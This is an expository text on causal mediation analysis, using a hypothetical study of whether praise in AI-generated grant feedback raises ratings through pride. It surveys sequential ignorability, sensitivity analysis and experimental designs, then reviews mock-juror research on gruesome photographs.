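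Recruiting more researchers would make the estimate of 4.2 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 6. *The trouble with triples* shows that measurement error can make data from any causal arrangement of three variables look like partial mediation, even when nothing passes through the mediator, and that a larger sample makes this mistake more likely.

Dividing the estimate by the reliability gives the true value here, since 4.2 / 0.7 = 6. But if the reliability figure is wrong, the corrected estimate will be too. If the true reliability were 0.8 and the researcher used 0.7, the uncorrected estimate would be 4.8 and the corrected one about 6.9 instead of 6. The researcher should also calculate reliability separately within each version. Pooling the groups counts the pride added by the praise as natural variation between people, which makes the scale look more reliable than it is.

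The correction works only for random errors. Some people choose high numbers on every scale, which makes pride and scores rise together and inflates the indirect effect. Others may be embarrassed to admit that a compliment from a machine pleased them. If everyone who read the praise understated their pride by 1 point, the praise would appear to add 1 point of pride instead of 2, and the estimated indirect effect would be 3 even if the scale had no random error.

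## Estimating how much of the rating difference passes through the state

A study that records each researcher's pride and score can try to estimate how much of the praise's effect on the score passes through pride. In the running example, the praise adds 7 points, and 6 of them come from pride according to the equations behind the example. A real study has only the answers of people who each read one version, so splitting the effect requires an assumption that random assignment does not guarantee.

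### Defining the effects

Take a single researcher. M(1) is the pride they would feel after reading the original, and M(0) is the pride they would feel after reading the stripped version. Y(t, m) is the score they would give after reading version t if their pride were m. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes, because only some of them ever occur. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, use them to define three effects:

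- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect: Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))
- Direct effect: Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

The indirect effect is the change in the rating when the version stays fixed and pride goes from the level the stripped version would produce to the level the original would produce. The direct effect is the change in the rating when pride stays fixed and the version changes. A study estimates the average of each effect over all researchers.

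In the example, M(0) is 3, M(1) is 5 and Y(t, m) = 50 + 3m + t. This gives four scores:

| | Pride of 3, as after the stripped version | Pride of 5, as after the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the original | 60 | 66 |
| Reads the stripped version | 59 | 65 |

The indirect effect is the difference within either row, 6 points, and the direct effect is the difference within either column, 1 point. The total effect is 66 − 59 = 7 points.

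The indirect effect can differ between the rows. Suppose each point of pride adds 3 points to the score of the original but only 2 to the score of the stripped version. If the other three scores stay the same, the 65 becomes 63. The indirect effect is then 6 with the original and 4 with the stripped version, so the total of 7 splits into either 6 + 1 or 4 + 3. A study that finds such a difference should report both splits.

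Only the 66 and the 59 are observable. The 60 is the average score researchers would give if they read the praise but felt only as proud as the stripped version would have made them. Nobody is ever in that position, because anyone who reads the original feels as proud as the original makes them. A researcher who reports a pride of 3 after reading the praise might have been at 1 after reading the stripped version.

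Imai and colleagues point out that this problem is worse than the usual one in causal research. The usual problem is that each researcher reads only one version, so we can't observe the total effect on any one researcher. Random assignment solves that on average, because we can get the 66 from one group and the 59 from the other, but we can't get the 60 or the 65 from any group.

### Two regressions and a product

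The usual method fills the gap by fitting two equations to the data:

M = i + aT + error

Y = j + bM + c′T + error

Here i and j are constants. The coefficient a is the difference in pride between the versions. Among people who read the same version, b is the difference in score that goes with one more point of pride. Among people who are equally proud, c′ is the difference in score between the versions. The product a × b estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect.

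In the example, a is 2, b is 3 and c′ is 1, so the method gives an indirect effect of 2 × 3 = 6 and a direct effect of 1. These equations assume that a one-point increase in pride has the same effect on the rating with both versions. If that effect might differ, the researcher can add a T × M term to the second equation and calculate an indirect effect for each version.

### Why random assignment does not protect the split

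The product is correct only under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, the version each researcher reads must be randomly assigned, which the experimenter can ensure. Second, among researchers who read the same version and have the same measured characteristics, pride must be unrelated to the score they would give at any fixed level of pride. The study must therefore have measured any trait that makes people both prouder and more generous with their scores.

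Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, write that a study's design rarely supports the second part and that data cannot verify it. The problem can remain even with random assignment, which normally removes the need to worry about hidden traits. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with an imaginary calculus course in which some classes are randomly assigned weekly quizzes. The question is whether the quizzes improve grades by making students study more.

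Alexa's class had quizzes and Siri's did not, yet both students studied for 28 hours. Siri studied that long without quizzes to push her, so she probably loves math more than Alexa does and will probably get the better grade. Among students who studied equally long, having quizzes therefore predicts a lower grade, even though quizzes help. Random assignment made the classes alike in their love of math, but the second regression compares students with equal study hours, who can still differ in how much they love it.

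### The error in numbers

The same thing can happen with feedback on a grant proposal. Suppose researchers differ in how much they like warm people. Call this liking L, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each unit of L adds 1 to pride, because such people take any help as a compliment, and 2 to the score, because they are generous to anyone who helps. The other variation in pride, e, also has a variance of 1:

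M = 3 + 2T + L + e

Y = 50 + 3M + T + 2L

L averages 0 in both groups, so average pride is still 5 and 3, and the average scores are still 66 and 59.

Among people who read the same version, pride has a variance of 2, and half of that comes from L. Someone whose pride is 1 point above the group's average therefore has an L about 0.5 above average, which adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point to the score. The regression coefficient on pride includes that point, so b = 3 + 1 = 4. The estimated indirect effect is 2 × 4 = 8, which is more than the total effect of 7, so the estimated direct effect is 7 − 8 = −1.

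The sign is negative for the same reason that Siri got a better grade. Consider researchers who all report a pride of 5. Those who read the original are typical of their group and give an average score of 66. Those who read the stripped version are 2 points prouder than their group's average, so their L averages 1, and they give an average score of 65 + 2 = 67. The praise added a point by routes other than pride, but someone who saw this result might conclude that researchers marked it down as padding.

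The method can also find an indirect effect where there is none. Suppose pride has no influence on the score and all 7 points are direct, so that Y = 59 + 7T + 2L. The regression still gives 1 point per point of pride:

| | Effect per point of pride | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride matters: truth | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Pride matters: estimate | 4 | 8 | −1 |
| Pride does not matter: truth | 0 | 0 | 7 |
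| Pride does not matter: estimate | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A larger sample would bring the estimates closer to 8 and 2, and checking how well the equations fit would not expose the error. A related difficulty is that different causal arrangements in a three-variable mediation model can imply the same statistical associations (Cintron, 2026). The earlier case in which the score raised reported pride is one example.

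### What to measure before the reply

If the study had measured L without error and included it in the second regression, b would have been 3 instead of 4. An imprecise measure helps less. If half its variance is random error, b falls only to 3.67, and the indirect effect falls from 8 to 7.33.

Good things to measure are how highly researchers rate their own proposals, how much they usually enjoy compliments, and how generously they score a standard piece of feedback on someone else's work. Researchers should answer these questions before they read the reply, because it could change their answers.

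Pride from before the reply can also make the estimated indirect effect too small. The estimate of b comes from differences in pride among people who read the same version, and some of those differences come from pride they already felt. People may discount a feeling when they know that it comes from something else. Suppose half the variance in pride comes from things like winning a prize, and researchers ignore that pride completely when they score the feedback. Each point of pride from the feedback still adds 3 points to the score, but b falls to 1.5, and the estimated indirect effect falls from 6 to 3. Asking about pride before the reply and including the answer in the regression can correct this, but the question may affect what follows.

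### What the data can establish without the assumption

Imai and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest average indirect effects compatible with the data when researchers randomize the treatment but assume nothing about the mediator. They considered a mediator and an outcome with two values each, such as high or low pride and a favourable or unfavourable verdict, and found that the range of possible effects always includes zero.

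The reason is that pride may never have changed anyone's verdict, and proud people may have given favourable verdicts only because of hidden traits. Randomizing the versions produces no evidence against this.

Their main illustration is an experiment that Brader, Valentino and Suhay published in 2008. Participants read a short news story about immigration, with either a negative or a positive tone and a picture of either a Latino or a white man. They then answered questions about their anxiety and said whether immigration should increase or decrease. The experimenters suspected that the negative story about a Latino immigrant would raise opposition by making people anxious. The results agreed with that:

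| | Negative story, Latino man (68 people) | Other stories (198 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 60.3% | 32.8% | 27.5 points |
| Opposed to immigration | 82.4% | 64.1% | 18.2 points |

Brader and colleagues used a linear model to estimate how much of the effect on opposition passed through anxiety. Imai and colleagues object that this requires sequential ignorability, which is unlikely to hold because the experiment randomized the story but not people's anxiety. For example, people who already worry about immigration may be both more anxious after any story about it and more opposed to it.

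To show how much depends on the assumption, Imai and colleagues generated a hypothetical population that could have produced these results. The possible indirect effects ranged from −17.5 to 82.5 percentage points with the negative story held fixed, and from −64.2 to 35.9 with the other stories held fixed.

Both ranges are about 100 points wide, entirely because nobody can observe the combination the indirect effect depends on. About 82.5% of the population opposed immigration after the negative story. The indirect effect is this share minus the share who would have been opposed after the same story if they had been only as anxious as another story would have made them. That second share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Imai and colleagues had built the population themselves, so they knew that the true indirect effects were 30.1 and −4.5 points. An experiment that randomized only the story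 could not have shown that the first effect was positive.

The same reasoning applies to a score from 0 to 100. The original averages 66, and the missing score could in principle be anything from 0 to 100, so the indirect effect could be anywhere from −34 to 66. Recruiting more researchers would not narrow this range, because it comes from the missing score rather than from sampling error.

### Why it is not enough that the praise raised pride

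Some studies avoid mediation analysis and report only that the treatment changed the mediator. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an intermediate outcome test. They reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals and found that 161 tested for a causal mechanism. Roughly 40% of these used an intermediate outcome test, and only 16 used formal mediation analysis.

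The test would show that praise adds 2 points of pride on average, but not whether pride explains any of the higher score. Pride may have no effect on the score. Even if it does on average, the people whose pride changes may not be the people whose scores depend on it. Suppose half of the researchers love compliments but score strictly by the quality of the advice. Praise raises their pride by 4 points, and pride doesn't affect their scores. The other half don't care about compliments but score more generously when they feel proud. Praise doesn't change their pride, though each extra point of pride would add 6 points to their scores.

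On average, praise then adds 2 points of pride and each point of pride adds 3 points to the score, as in the original example. The product is still 6, but the true indirect effect is zero for every researcher.

A study could also find no change in average pride even though some of the effect passes through pride. Suppose praise raises pride by 2 in half the researchers and embarrasses the other half, lowering it by 2. If each point of pride adds 3 points to the scores the first half give but doesn't change the scores the other half give, the average indirect effect is 3 points.

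Blackwell and colleagues show that the test can rule out an indirect effect if the treatment moves everyone's mediator in the same direction or not at all. If praise never lowers anyone's pride, an average change of zero means that nobody's pride changed. They suggest checking the assumption by looking for subgroups in which the treatment has the opposite effect. Finding none doesn't prove the assumption, since a few people in every subgroup may still react the other way. The assumption is doubtful for praise, because some people find flattery patronising.

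A field experiment in Chile, reanalysed by Blackwell and colleagues, shows that a large change in feeling can be weak evidence about what the feeling caused. Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2022) randomly assigned about 500 university students to tour a museum about victims of the Pinochet dictatorship or to skip it. All the students then answered questions about their feelings and views on democracy. The tour raised the share of students with above-median negative emotion by 46 percentage points and the share with above-median support for democratic institutions by 15 points. Balcells and colleagues thought the emotions were a likely reason for the change in views.

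Without further assumptions, the indirect effect through negative emotion could be anything from −22 to 80 points. The range was narrower under the assumption that the tour never reduced anyone's negative emotion, which is fairly plausible for such a museum, but still included zero. Negative emotion might explain all of the change in views or none of it.

The one-direction assumption is more useful for finding out whether pride is the whole explanation. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) provides tests of whether a treatment works only through a given mediator. Suppose each researcher is either proud or not and gives either a high or a low score. If praise never lowers pride, anyone who isn't proud after reading the original wouldn't have been proud after reading the stripped version either. If praise also works only through pride, these people would have given both versions the same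 score. So the share of researchers who are not proud but give a high score can't be larger with the original than with the stripped version.

If that share is 25% with the original and 10% with the stripped version, at least 15% of researchers gave a high score because of the praise even though it did not make them proud, so pride cannot fully explain the rating difference. This conclusion does not require the second part of sequential ignorability, but it does require accurate reports of pride, since proud researchers who deny being proud could produce the same pattern.

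### Impressions and feelings that the output also causes

The praise may make the system seem more competent. A compliment from a competent reader is more gratifying, and people are likely to score a system higher if they consider it competent. Perceived competence would then influence both pride and the score, as the liking for warm people did. But the study cannot measure perceived competence before the reply, because the reply causes it.

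Suppose the praise raises perceived competence by 1 point, and each point of perceived competence adds 1 to pride and 1 to the score. The praise also adds 1 to pride by itself, and each point of pride adds 3 to the score. The 7 points then come from three routes:

| Route | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| Praise → pride → score | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Praise → perceived competence → pride → score | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |
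| Praise → perceived competence → score | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The indirect effect through pride is 6 by the definitions above, because it includes pride that came from perceived competence. Suppose perceived competence also varies for reasons unrelated to the praise, with a variance of 1, and the remaining variance in pride is still 1. A regression that leaves out perceived competence then gives b = 3.5, and pride appears to explain all 7 points.

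Including perceived competence in the regression for the score brings b back to 3, and the product is again 2 × 3 = 6. Including it in the regression for pride as well would be a mistake, because that would leave out the second route, reducing a from 2 to 1 and the product to 3.

This correction works because every effect in the example is linear and the same for everyone. Imai and colleagues warn that without such restrictions, sequential ignorability does not allow a common cause that arises after the treatment, even when the study has measured it. In *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, Yamamoto and Imai (2013) developed alternative assumptions for mediators that influence one another. They applied these assumptions to three experiments on media framing and public opinion, and found that the original conclusions depended heavily on assuming the mechanisms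 were independent.

An output can also induce several states that influence one another. A warning about a deadline may make a rater anxious, and the anxiety may make them rush. Analysing each state separately may count the same rating points twice, as with the overlapping perceptions in Li and Shih's study. If both states are in the same regression, the coefficient for anxiety leaves out any effect anxiety has by making people rush. Interpreting that coefficient requires knowing which state causes the other.

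When the order of the states is unclear, the researcher can treat all the measured states as a single mediator. The regression for the score then includes the version and every state, and subtracting the version's coefficient from the total effect gives the amount that passes through any of the states. If that amount is 5 of 7 points, the researcher cannot tell how many of the 5 are due to anxiety. The estimate also depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both the states and the score.

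### Sensitivity analysis and how to report it

No researcher can be sure of having measured every common cause of pride and the score. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. One common method, which Ohnishi and Li trace to a 2010 paper by Imai and others, uses the correlation between the errors in the two regressions, called ρ. If an unmeasured trait raises both pride and scores, people who are prouder than the first regression predicts also tend to give higher scores than the second predicts, and ρ is positive. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The researcher cannot estimate ρ from the data, and so tries a range of values.

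For any assumed effect of pride b, the corresponding correlation is

ρ = (C − bV) / √(V × (S − 2bC + b²V))

where V is the variance of pride, S is the variance of the score and C is their covariance, all among people who read the same version. Take the study that estimated an indirect effect of 8 points because it had not measured the liking for warm people. There V is 2 and C is 8. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, S is 400, and the results are approximately:

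| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 |
| 0.07 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.22 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 7 |

The second row gives the true values in this example. A correlation of only 0.07 was enough to produce an error of 2 points, because pride accounts for only a small part of the variation in scores. Researchers should therefore not dismiss a value of ρ just because it would be small in another context.

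A measured trait can help judge which values of ρ are realistic. If omitting researchers' ratings of their own proposals from the analysis would create a ρ of 0.07, an unmeasured trait would have to create about four times as much correlation to account for the entire indirect effect. Negative values also belong in the table, because discounting of outside pride can make the estimate too low.

A single ρ also assumes that the hidden trait matters equally with both versions. A liking for warm people might matter more when the reply contains praise. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) allows a separate ρ for each group. Ohnishi and Li note that a single number is easy to report but hides differences between groups and between levels of the mediator, while a more detailed description of the hidden trait is harder to specify and justify.

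Some people may find it easier to think about the trait itself than about a correlation. *MediPFN* (2026) bounds the error by multiplying the largest difference the trait makes to the outcome by the largest difference in how common the trait is between treated and untreated people with the same value of the mediator. If the trait adds at most 8 points to the score, and is at most 25 percentage points more common with one version than with the other among equally proud researchers, the error is at most 8 × 0.25 = 2 points.

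With 200 researchers per version, a report on the study in the table might read:

Praise raised the average score by 7 points and average pride by 2 points. If no unmeasured factor affects both pride and the score, the estimated effect through pride is 8 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 10.9). This estimate would fall to 4 points if the errors for pride and the score had a correlation of 0.15, and to zero if the correlation were 0.28.

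The report should also list the traits the study measured before the reply and explain which unmeasured ones seem most likely to matter. The confidence interval covers only chance variation. In this example the interval happens to include the true value of 6, but with 2,000 researchers per version it would run from about 7.1 to 8.9 and exclude that value.

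## Experiments that change the state directly

In a regression, a hidden trait can look like an effect of pride because experimenters choose who reads which version but not who feels proud. If they could choose both, hidden traits would be equally common at every level of pride, and experimenters wouldn't need to measure them. Imai and colleagues describe several designs meant to give experimenters control over both.

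### The parallel design

The experimenter randomly divides the raters into two groups and runs a different experiment on each:

1. In the first group, chance decides which version each rater reads, and pride is left alone.
2. In the second group, chance decides both the version and the level of pride.

In the running example, the first group gives the original an average score of 66 and the stripped version 59, so the total effect is 7 points. Suppose the experimenter can hold pride at 5 in the second group, where readers of the original give an average of 66 and readers of the stripped version give 65. No group could supply that 65 when only the version was randomized. Pride is the same for both sets of readers, so the 1-point difference is the direct effect. The indirect effect is 7 − 1 = 6 points. If the experimenter uses several levels of pride, the direct effect is the average of the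 differences at each level.

One study can include both experiments. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* crosses high and low relative deprivation with raising, lowering or not changing people's belief that they can move up economically. If the belief explains the effect of deprivation, that effect should shrink in the groups where the experimenters raise or lower the belief. But the mediator in this study is a belief, which is probably easier to set than a feeling.

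### Setting the state without doing anything else

The design assumes that raters with a pride level of 5 give the same score whether the experimenter set their pride or they reached it on their own. Imai and colleagues write that without this assumption, the second experiment provides no information about the mechanism.

Emotions often violate it, because an experimenter can't set pride to 5 without giving people something to be proud of. To bring readers of the stripped version from 3 to 5, the experimenter might first give them a reasoning test and tell them they did very well. If they know the extra pride came from the test and ignore it when scoring the feedback, they will give 59 instead of 65. The direct effect then appears to be 66 − 59 = 7 points and the indirect effect zero. The test result might also make them more confident in their own judgment and harder on the feedback.

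### Interactions between the version and the state

The parallel design also assumes that, for every rater, a change in pride has the same effect on the score of both versions. In the earlier case where a point of pride adds 3 points to the original's score but only 2 to the stripped version's, the true indirect effect is 6 or 4, depending on which version stays fixed. The parallel design's answer depends on where the experimenter holds pride:

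| Pride held at | Original | Stripped version | Apparent direct effect | Apparent indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 66 | 63 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row matches neither true effect, because no version raises pride to 9. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* that subtracting the effect with a fixed mediator from the total effect gives a mixture of the indirect effect and the interaction. In their study of hypothetical mayoral candidates, the mediator was the candidate's party, which an experimenter can set by printing it on the profile. Even with a mediator that can be set directly, the change in an attribute's effect when party was printed did not always correspond to an indirect effect through party.

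Holding pride at two or more levels would expose the interaction in the table, but an interaction can also cancel out on average. Imai and colleagues construct a case that, applied to the grant study, has half the raters feel proud only after the original and half only after the stripped version. Every rater judges both versions favourably, but would judge either one unfavourably if their pride were the opposite of what that version produces. When the experimenter sets pride at random, every combination of version and pride gets 50% favourable verdicts. The experiment therefore detects no indirect effect, although changing pride alone would reverse every rater's verdict. Each rater still gives both versions the same verdict because an equal and opposite direct effect cancels the indirect one.

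Interactions also occur in real data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Imai and colleagues discuss a 2006 experiment by Knoch and others, who used magnetic pulses to change activity in a brain region thought to influence responses to unfair offers. All the participants wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was stimulating them, so suspicion of the manipulation was unlikely to affect their decisions. But the pulses had less effect on responses to fair offers than to unfair ones, which violates the no-interaction assumption.

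### Nudging a state that nobody can set

Imai and colleagues propose the parallel encouragement design for states that an experimenter can influence but not fix. The first group is the same as before. In the second, the experimenter randomly assigns each rater a version and either a nudge toward more pride, a nudge toward less, or no nudge. A common nudge is to have people write about an event that made them feel the emotion.

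The nudge must affect the verdict only through the state, and it must not move anyone's state in the wrong direction. Imai and colleagues describe how a writing task could violate both conditions in the experiment on news stories about immigration. Someone asked to write about a frightening experience might infer that the study is about the dangers of immigration, and that inference could affect their answers regardless of their anxiety. Writing about fear can also relieve it, so a task meant to raise anxiety could lower it.

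The design is most informative about compliers, the raters whose state responds to a nudge. If pride is either high or low, a complier is someone who becomes proud only when nudged upward, or who would be proud unless nudged downward. Pride may affect verdicts differently among raters who would be proud, or not proud, regardless of the nudge. A different nudge would also have different compliers, so results from a writing task may not apply to people who respond only to a film.

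To compare the designs, Imai and colleagues used the hypothetical population they had built to match the immigration experiment. The table gives the range of average indirect effects through anxiety, in percentage points of opposition to immigration, that each design would leave possible with unlimited data:

| Design | Negative story about a Latino man | Other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Only the story randomized | −17.5 to 82.5 | −64.2 to 35.9 |
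| Parallel | 9.0 to 69.3 | −36.2 to 35.8 |
| Encouragement, all participants | 2.6 to 71.8 | −40.3 to 35.9 |
| Encouragement, compliers only | 8.9 to 68.6 | −21.2 to 18.3 |

With the negative story, 73.0% of people were compliers, compared with 39.2% with the other stories. The true effects were 30.1 and −4.5 points for everyone, and 39.2 and 1.4 points for compliers.

These ranges allow for any interaction between the story and anxiety. Both new designs show that anxiety raised opposition after the negative story, which randomizing the story alone could not show. But the ranges are still about 60 to 70 points wide, and they depend on the assumption that the nudges worked only through anxiety and never backfired.

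### Why the crossover design suits emotions badly

In a crossover design, each rater reads one version of the feedback, reports their pride and scores the feedback. They then read the other version while the experimenter holds their pride at the level they first reported. This works only if the first round doesn't affect the second. Pride can linger, and even after it fades, raters will remember the criticisms of their proposal. The design is better suited to studies of hiring, where an experimenter can send the same résumé under different names to different employers.

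### Why multiplying two averages can give the wrong sign

Multiplying the average effects from two separate experiments can give the wrong indirect effect. One experiment measures how much the praise changes pride, and the other measures how much a change in pride changes the score. An earlier example showed that the product can be 6 when the true indirect effect is zero. The true effect can even be negative.

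Suppose half the researchers enjoy compliments, but become more confident and more critical of the feedback when they feel proud. The other half find the praise patronising, but are generous when something does make them proud:

| | Effect of praise on pride | Effect of each point of pride on the score | Effect of praise through pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy compliments | +5 | −1 | −5 |
| Find praise patronising | −1 | +7 | −7 |
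| Average | +2 | +3 | −6 |

The product of the averages is 2 × 3 = 6, but the average indirect effect is −6. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, gives the general formula. If a is the effect of the praise on one rater's pride and b is the effect of a point of pride on that rater's score, then

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance here is −12, because the people whose pride rises most are the ones whose scores fall when they feel proud. Experimenters cannot observe both effects in the same person, so the covariance is generally unknown.

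If the total effect is 7 points, the shortcut attributes 6 to pride and 1 to everything else, when the true figures are −6 and 13. The parallel design would give the correct figures if its assumptions held. With pride fixed, the original would score 13 points higher than the stripped version, which leaves 7 − 13 = −6 for pride. Another remedy is to ask people beforehand how they feel about flattery, estimate both effects separately for each type of person, and multiply them within each type before averaging across types. This works only if the people within each type respond alike.

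### Delaying the verdict

Another way to change an induced state is to let it fade. The experimenter randomly assigns some readers of each version to wait before scoring, and checks whether the gap between the two versions' scores shrinks. If half the pride from the praise fades during the wait, the original's score falls from 66 to 63 while the stripped version's stays at 59, so the gap shrinks from 7 to 4.

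Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested a delay in the ultimatum game with 168 students. Some of those who received an offer decided at once, while others saw the offer and spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before deciding. Nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro out of 10 immediately, but 66% accepted it after the delay. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. Neither the questionnaire's topic nor, for higher offers, the delay made a detectable difference. The effects on low offers are large, but only 42 people in each condition received offers, and many of those offers were not low.

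A longer delay had less effect in a larger online experiment. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008), people answered an offer immediately and then unexpectedly got a chance to change their answer 24 hours later. Of the 94 people offered 2 out of 10 euros in cash, 40 rejected the offer at first and 37 after the delay. Of the 112 people made the equivalent offer in tickets for a lottery with 500-euro prizes, 31 rejected it at first and 23 after the delay, a statistically significant drop.

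These participants had already given an answer and may have wanted to stick to it, which could explain the difference. A study of ratings should therefore put the delay before the first score rather than ask raters to revise one.

Anger at a low offer is a plausible explanation for the rejections, but Grimm and Mengel did not measure anger, and the delay also gave people time to think. A researcher who waits ten minutes may forget a criticism or realize that it is correct, and either could change the score even if the researcher's pride does not change. Asking raters to recall the criticisms after scoring the feedback would help detect forgetting. Delay is also a poor way to reduce time pressure if, according to the reply, the submission window closes within the hour.

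### Calming, warnings and other explanations

A calming task, such as a breathing exercise, is better suited to anxiety or anger than to pride. It takes time, so the comparison group needs an equally long neutral task to separate the effect of calming from the effect of delay. A calmer rater may also read more carefully or feel more generous, and the task may hint that the experimenter expects the text to be upsetting.

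Warning raters that the text may affect their mood is quicker, but it may change how they use a feeling without changing the feeling. They might still report a pride of 5 but deliberately lower the score. They might also stop treating the compliment as a sign that the system understood their proposal, which would reduce the direct effect too. Raters who see the stripped version after expecting flattery may rate the feedback higher because it is plain. A smaller gap after a warning is therefore weak evidence that pride caused the original gap.

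Reattribution means giving people another explanation for what they feel. It has some support from the 1983 experiment in which people could blame a soundproof room for their low mood. An experimenter could tell raters that the lighting makes some people tense, then check whether an alarming reply influences their scores less. The explanation has to be believable, may be a deception, and could make people tense by suggestion. Reattribution is also less promising for pride, because the compliment is already an obvious explanation.

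### Varying the amount of praise

In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green (2021) propose implicit-mediation analysis, which varies the treatment by adding or removing features that should affect some mediators and not others. Simonsohn describes the method as combining instrumental variables with several manipulations that are expected to move the mediator by different amounts. Instrumental variables is a statistical technique that here uses only the differences in the mediator that random assignment creates.

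Freire's *Lecture 20*, from a university course on experimental methods, illustrates the idea with a 2008 experiment on voting. Turnout was 29.7% among people who received no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter called voting a civic duty. It was 32.2% when the letter also said that researchers were studying them, 34.5% when it added their household's voting record, and 37.8% when it added their neighbours' records. Comparing these rates shows which additions mattered without measuring shame or pride.

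A grant study could write three versions with increasing amounts of praise and compare each with the stripped version. All four would contain the same criticisms and be about the same length. In the running example, the results might be:

| Version | Added pride | Added score |
|---|---|---|
| One mild compliment | 1 | 4 |
| Original | 2 | 7 |
| Lavish praise | 3 | 10 |

The three results fit the line

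added score = 1 + 3 × added pride

so each point of pride adds 3 points to the score, and the direct effect is 1. For the original, the indirect effect is again 2 × 3 = 6. Fu proposes fitting a line of this kind and shows that it does not require sequential ignorability. The liking for warm people that distorted the earlier regression does no harm here, because it is equally common among the readers of each version.

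Fitting the line also requires only group averages, so one set of readers can report their pride and another can give the scores. This keeps the question about pride from influencing the scores, but the estimate is less precise. With 200 scores per version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the original's indirect effect would run from about 2 to 10, even if the added pride were known exactly. Fu also warns that random error in the estimates of added pride can flatten the line, which matters most when few people read each version.

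The method assumes that versions that induce more pride do not also have larger direct effects. Graded praise may well violate this, because stronger praise could also be a stronger sign that the system understood the proposal. Suppose the direct effects are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points instead of 1 point each. The added scores become 3.5, 7 and 10.5, and the line attributes all 7 of the original's points to pride. The scores would be the same if pride had no effect and the direct effects were 3.5, 7 and 10.5. Adding more grades of the same praise would not show which explanation is right.

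A better set of versions would vary the kind of praise as well as the amount. One version could add an accurate summary of the proposal, which shows understanding without complimenting anyone. Another could add a compliment the system had no basis for in the proposal, such as how inspiring the researcher is as a colleague. If the summary raises the score as much as the original's praise does but leaves pride unchanged, apparent understanding is enough to explain the higher score. If only the baseless compliment raises both pride and the score, pride becomes the more likely explanation.

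## Evidence from mock jurors shown gruesome photographs

Psychologists who study juries have long run experiments that remove emotional content for some participants, measure participants' emotions and record their verdicts. The participants are mock jurors, who read or watch trial evidence and decide the case. A randomly chosen group also sees gruesome photographs of the victim, and participants report how disgusted or angry they felt. Judges in the United States can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, so courts need to know whether such photographs inform jurors or only upset them.

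Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) report in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* that nine published experiments tested whether an emotion mediates the effect of gruesome evidence on decisions about guilt. Disgust mediated the effect in three of the six experiments that measured it, and some form of anger did in two of the eight that measured anger.

### Anger and the choice of comparison

One of the nine is by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*. They gave 102 students evidence from a murder trial, with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The University of New South Wales's *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007) gives the conviction rates:

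| Photographs | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Gruesome | 41.2% |
| Neutral | 38.2% |
| None | 8.8% |

Nearly all of the increase in convictions came from having photographs at all. The neutral photographs are the closest here to a stripped version, because they keep the pictures and leave out the gore. If the three groups were equal in size, 14 students convicted after gruesome photographs and 13 after neutral ones. The university's announcement says that gruesome evidence makes jurors up to five times more likely to convict, which is roughly the ratio of the top row to the bottom one.

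Students who saw gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than students who saw none, and they gave more weight to the prosecution's evidence. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty attributed the extra weight to the anger. Because the comparison group saw no photographs at all, either difference could come from seeing photographs of any kind rather than from the gore. Anger at a defendant is also close to blame, since a student who thinks the defendant is innocent has little reason to feel it. Anger about the killing itself does not imply that the defendant did it, but van Doorn and colleagues report that the photographs did not increase that anger.

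### The same photographs in colour and in black and white

Salerno (2017) compared versions that differed less. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarizes the two experiments. In the first, 193 adults considered a murder case online. Everyone read descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Salerno randomly assigned some to see gruesome photographs too, either in colour or in black and white.

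Mock jurors who saw the gruesome photographs in colour convicted more often than those who saw only neutral ones, and in a mediation analysis, disgust accounted for the increase. The same photographs in black and white raised neither disgust nor convictions. Angrier participants were also more likely to convict, but the photographs did not make people angrier, so anger could not explain the increase.

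Both sets of photographs showed the same wounds, so information about the wounds is unlikely to explain the difference. Colour can add some information, such as how much of a dark stain is blood. Salerno therefore suggests using black and white when the colour and quantity of blood have no bearing on guilt.

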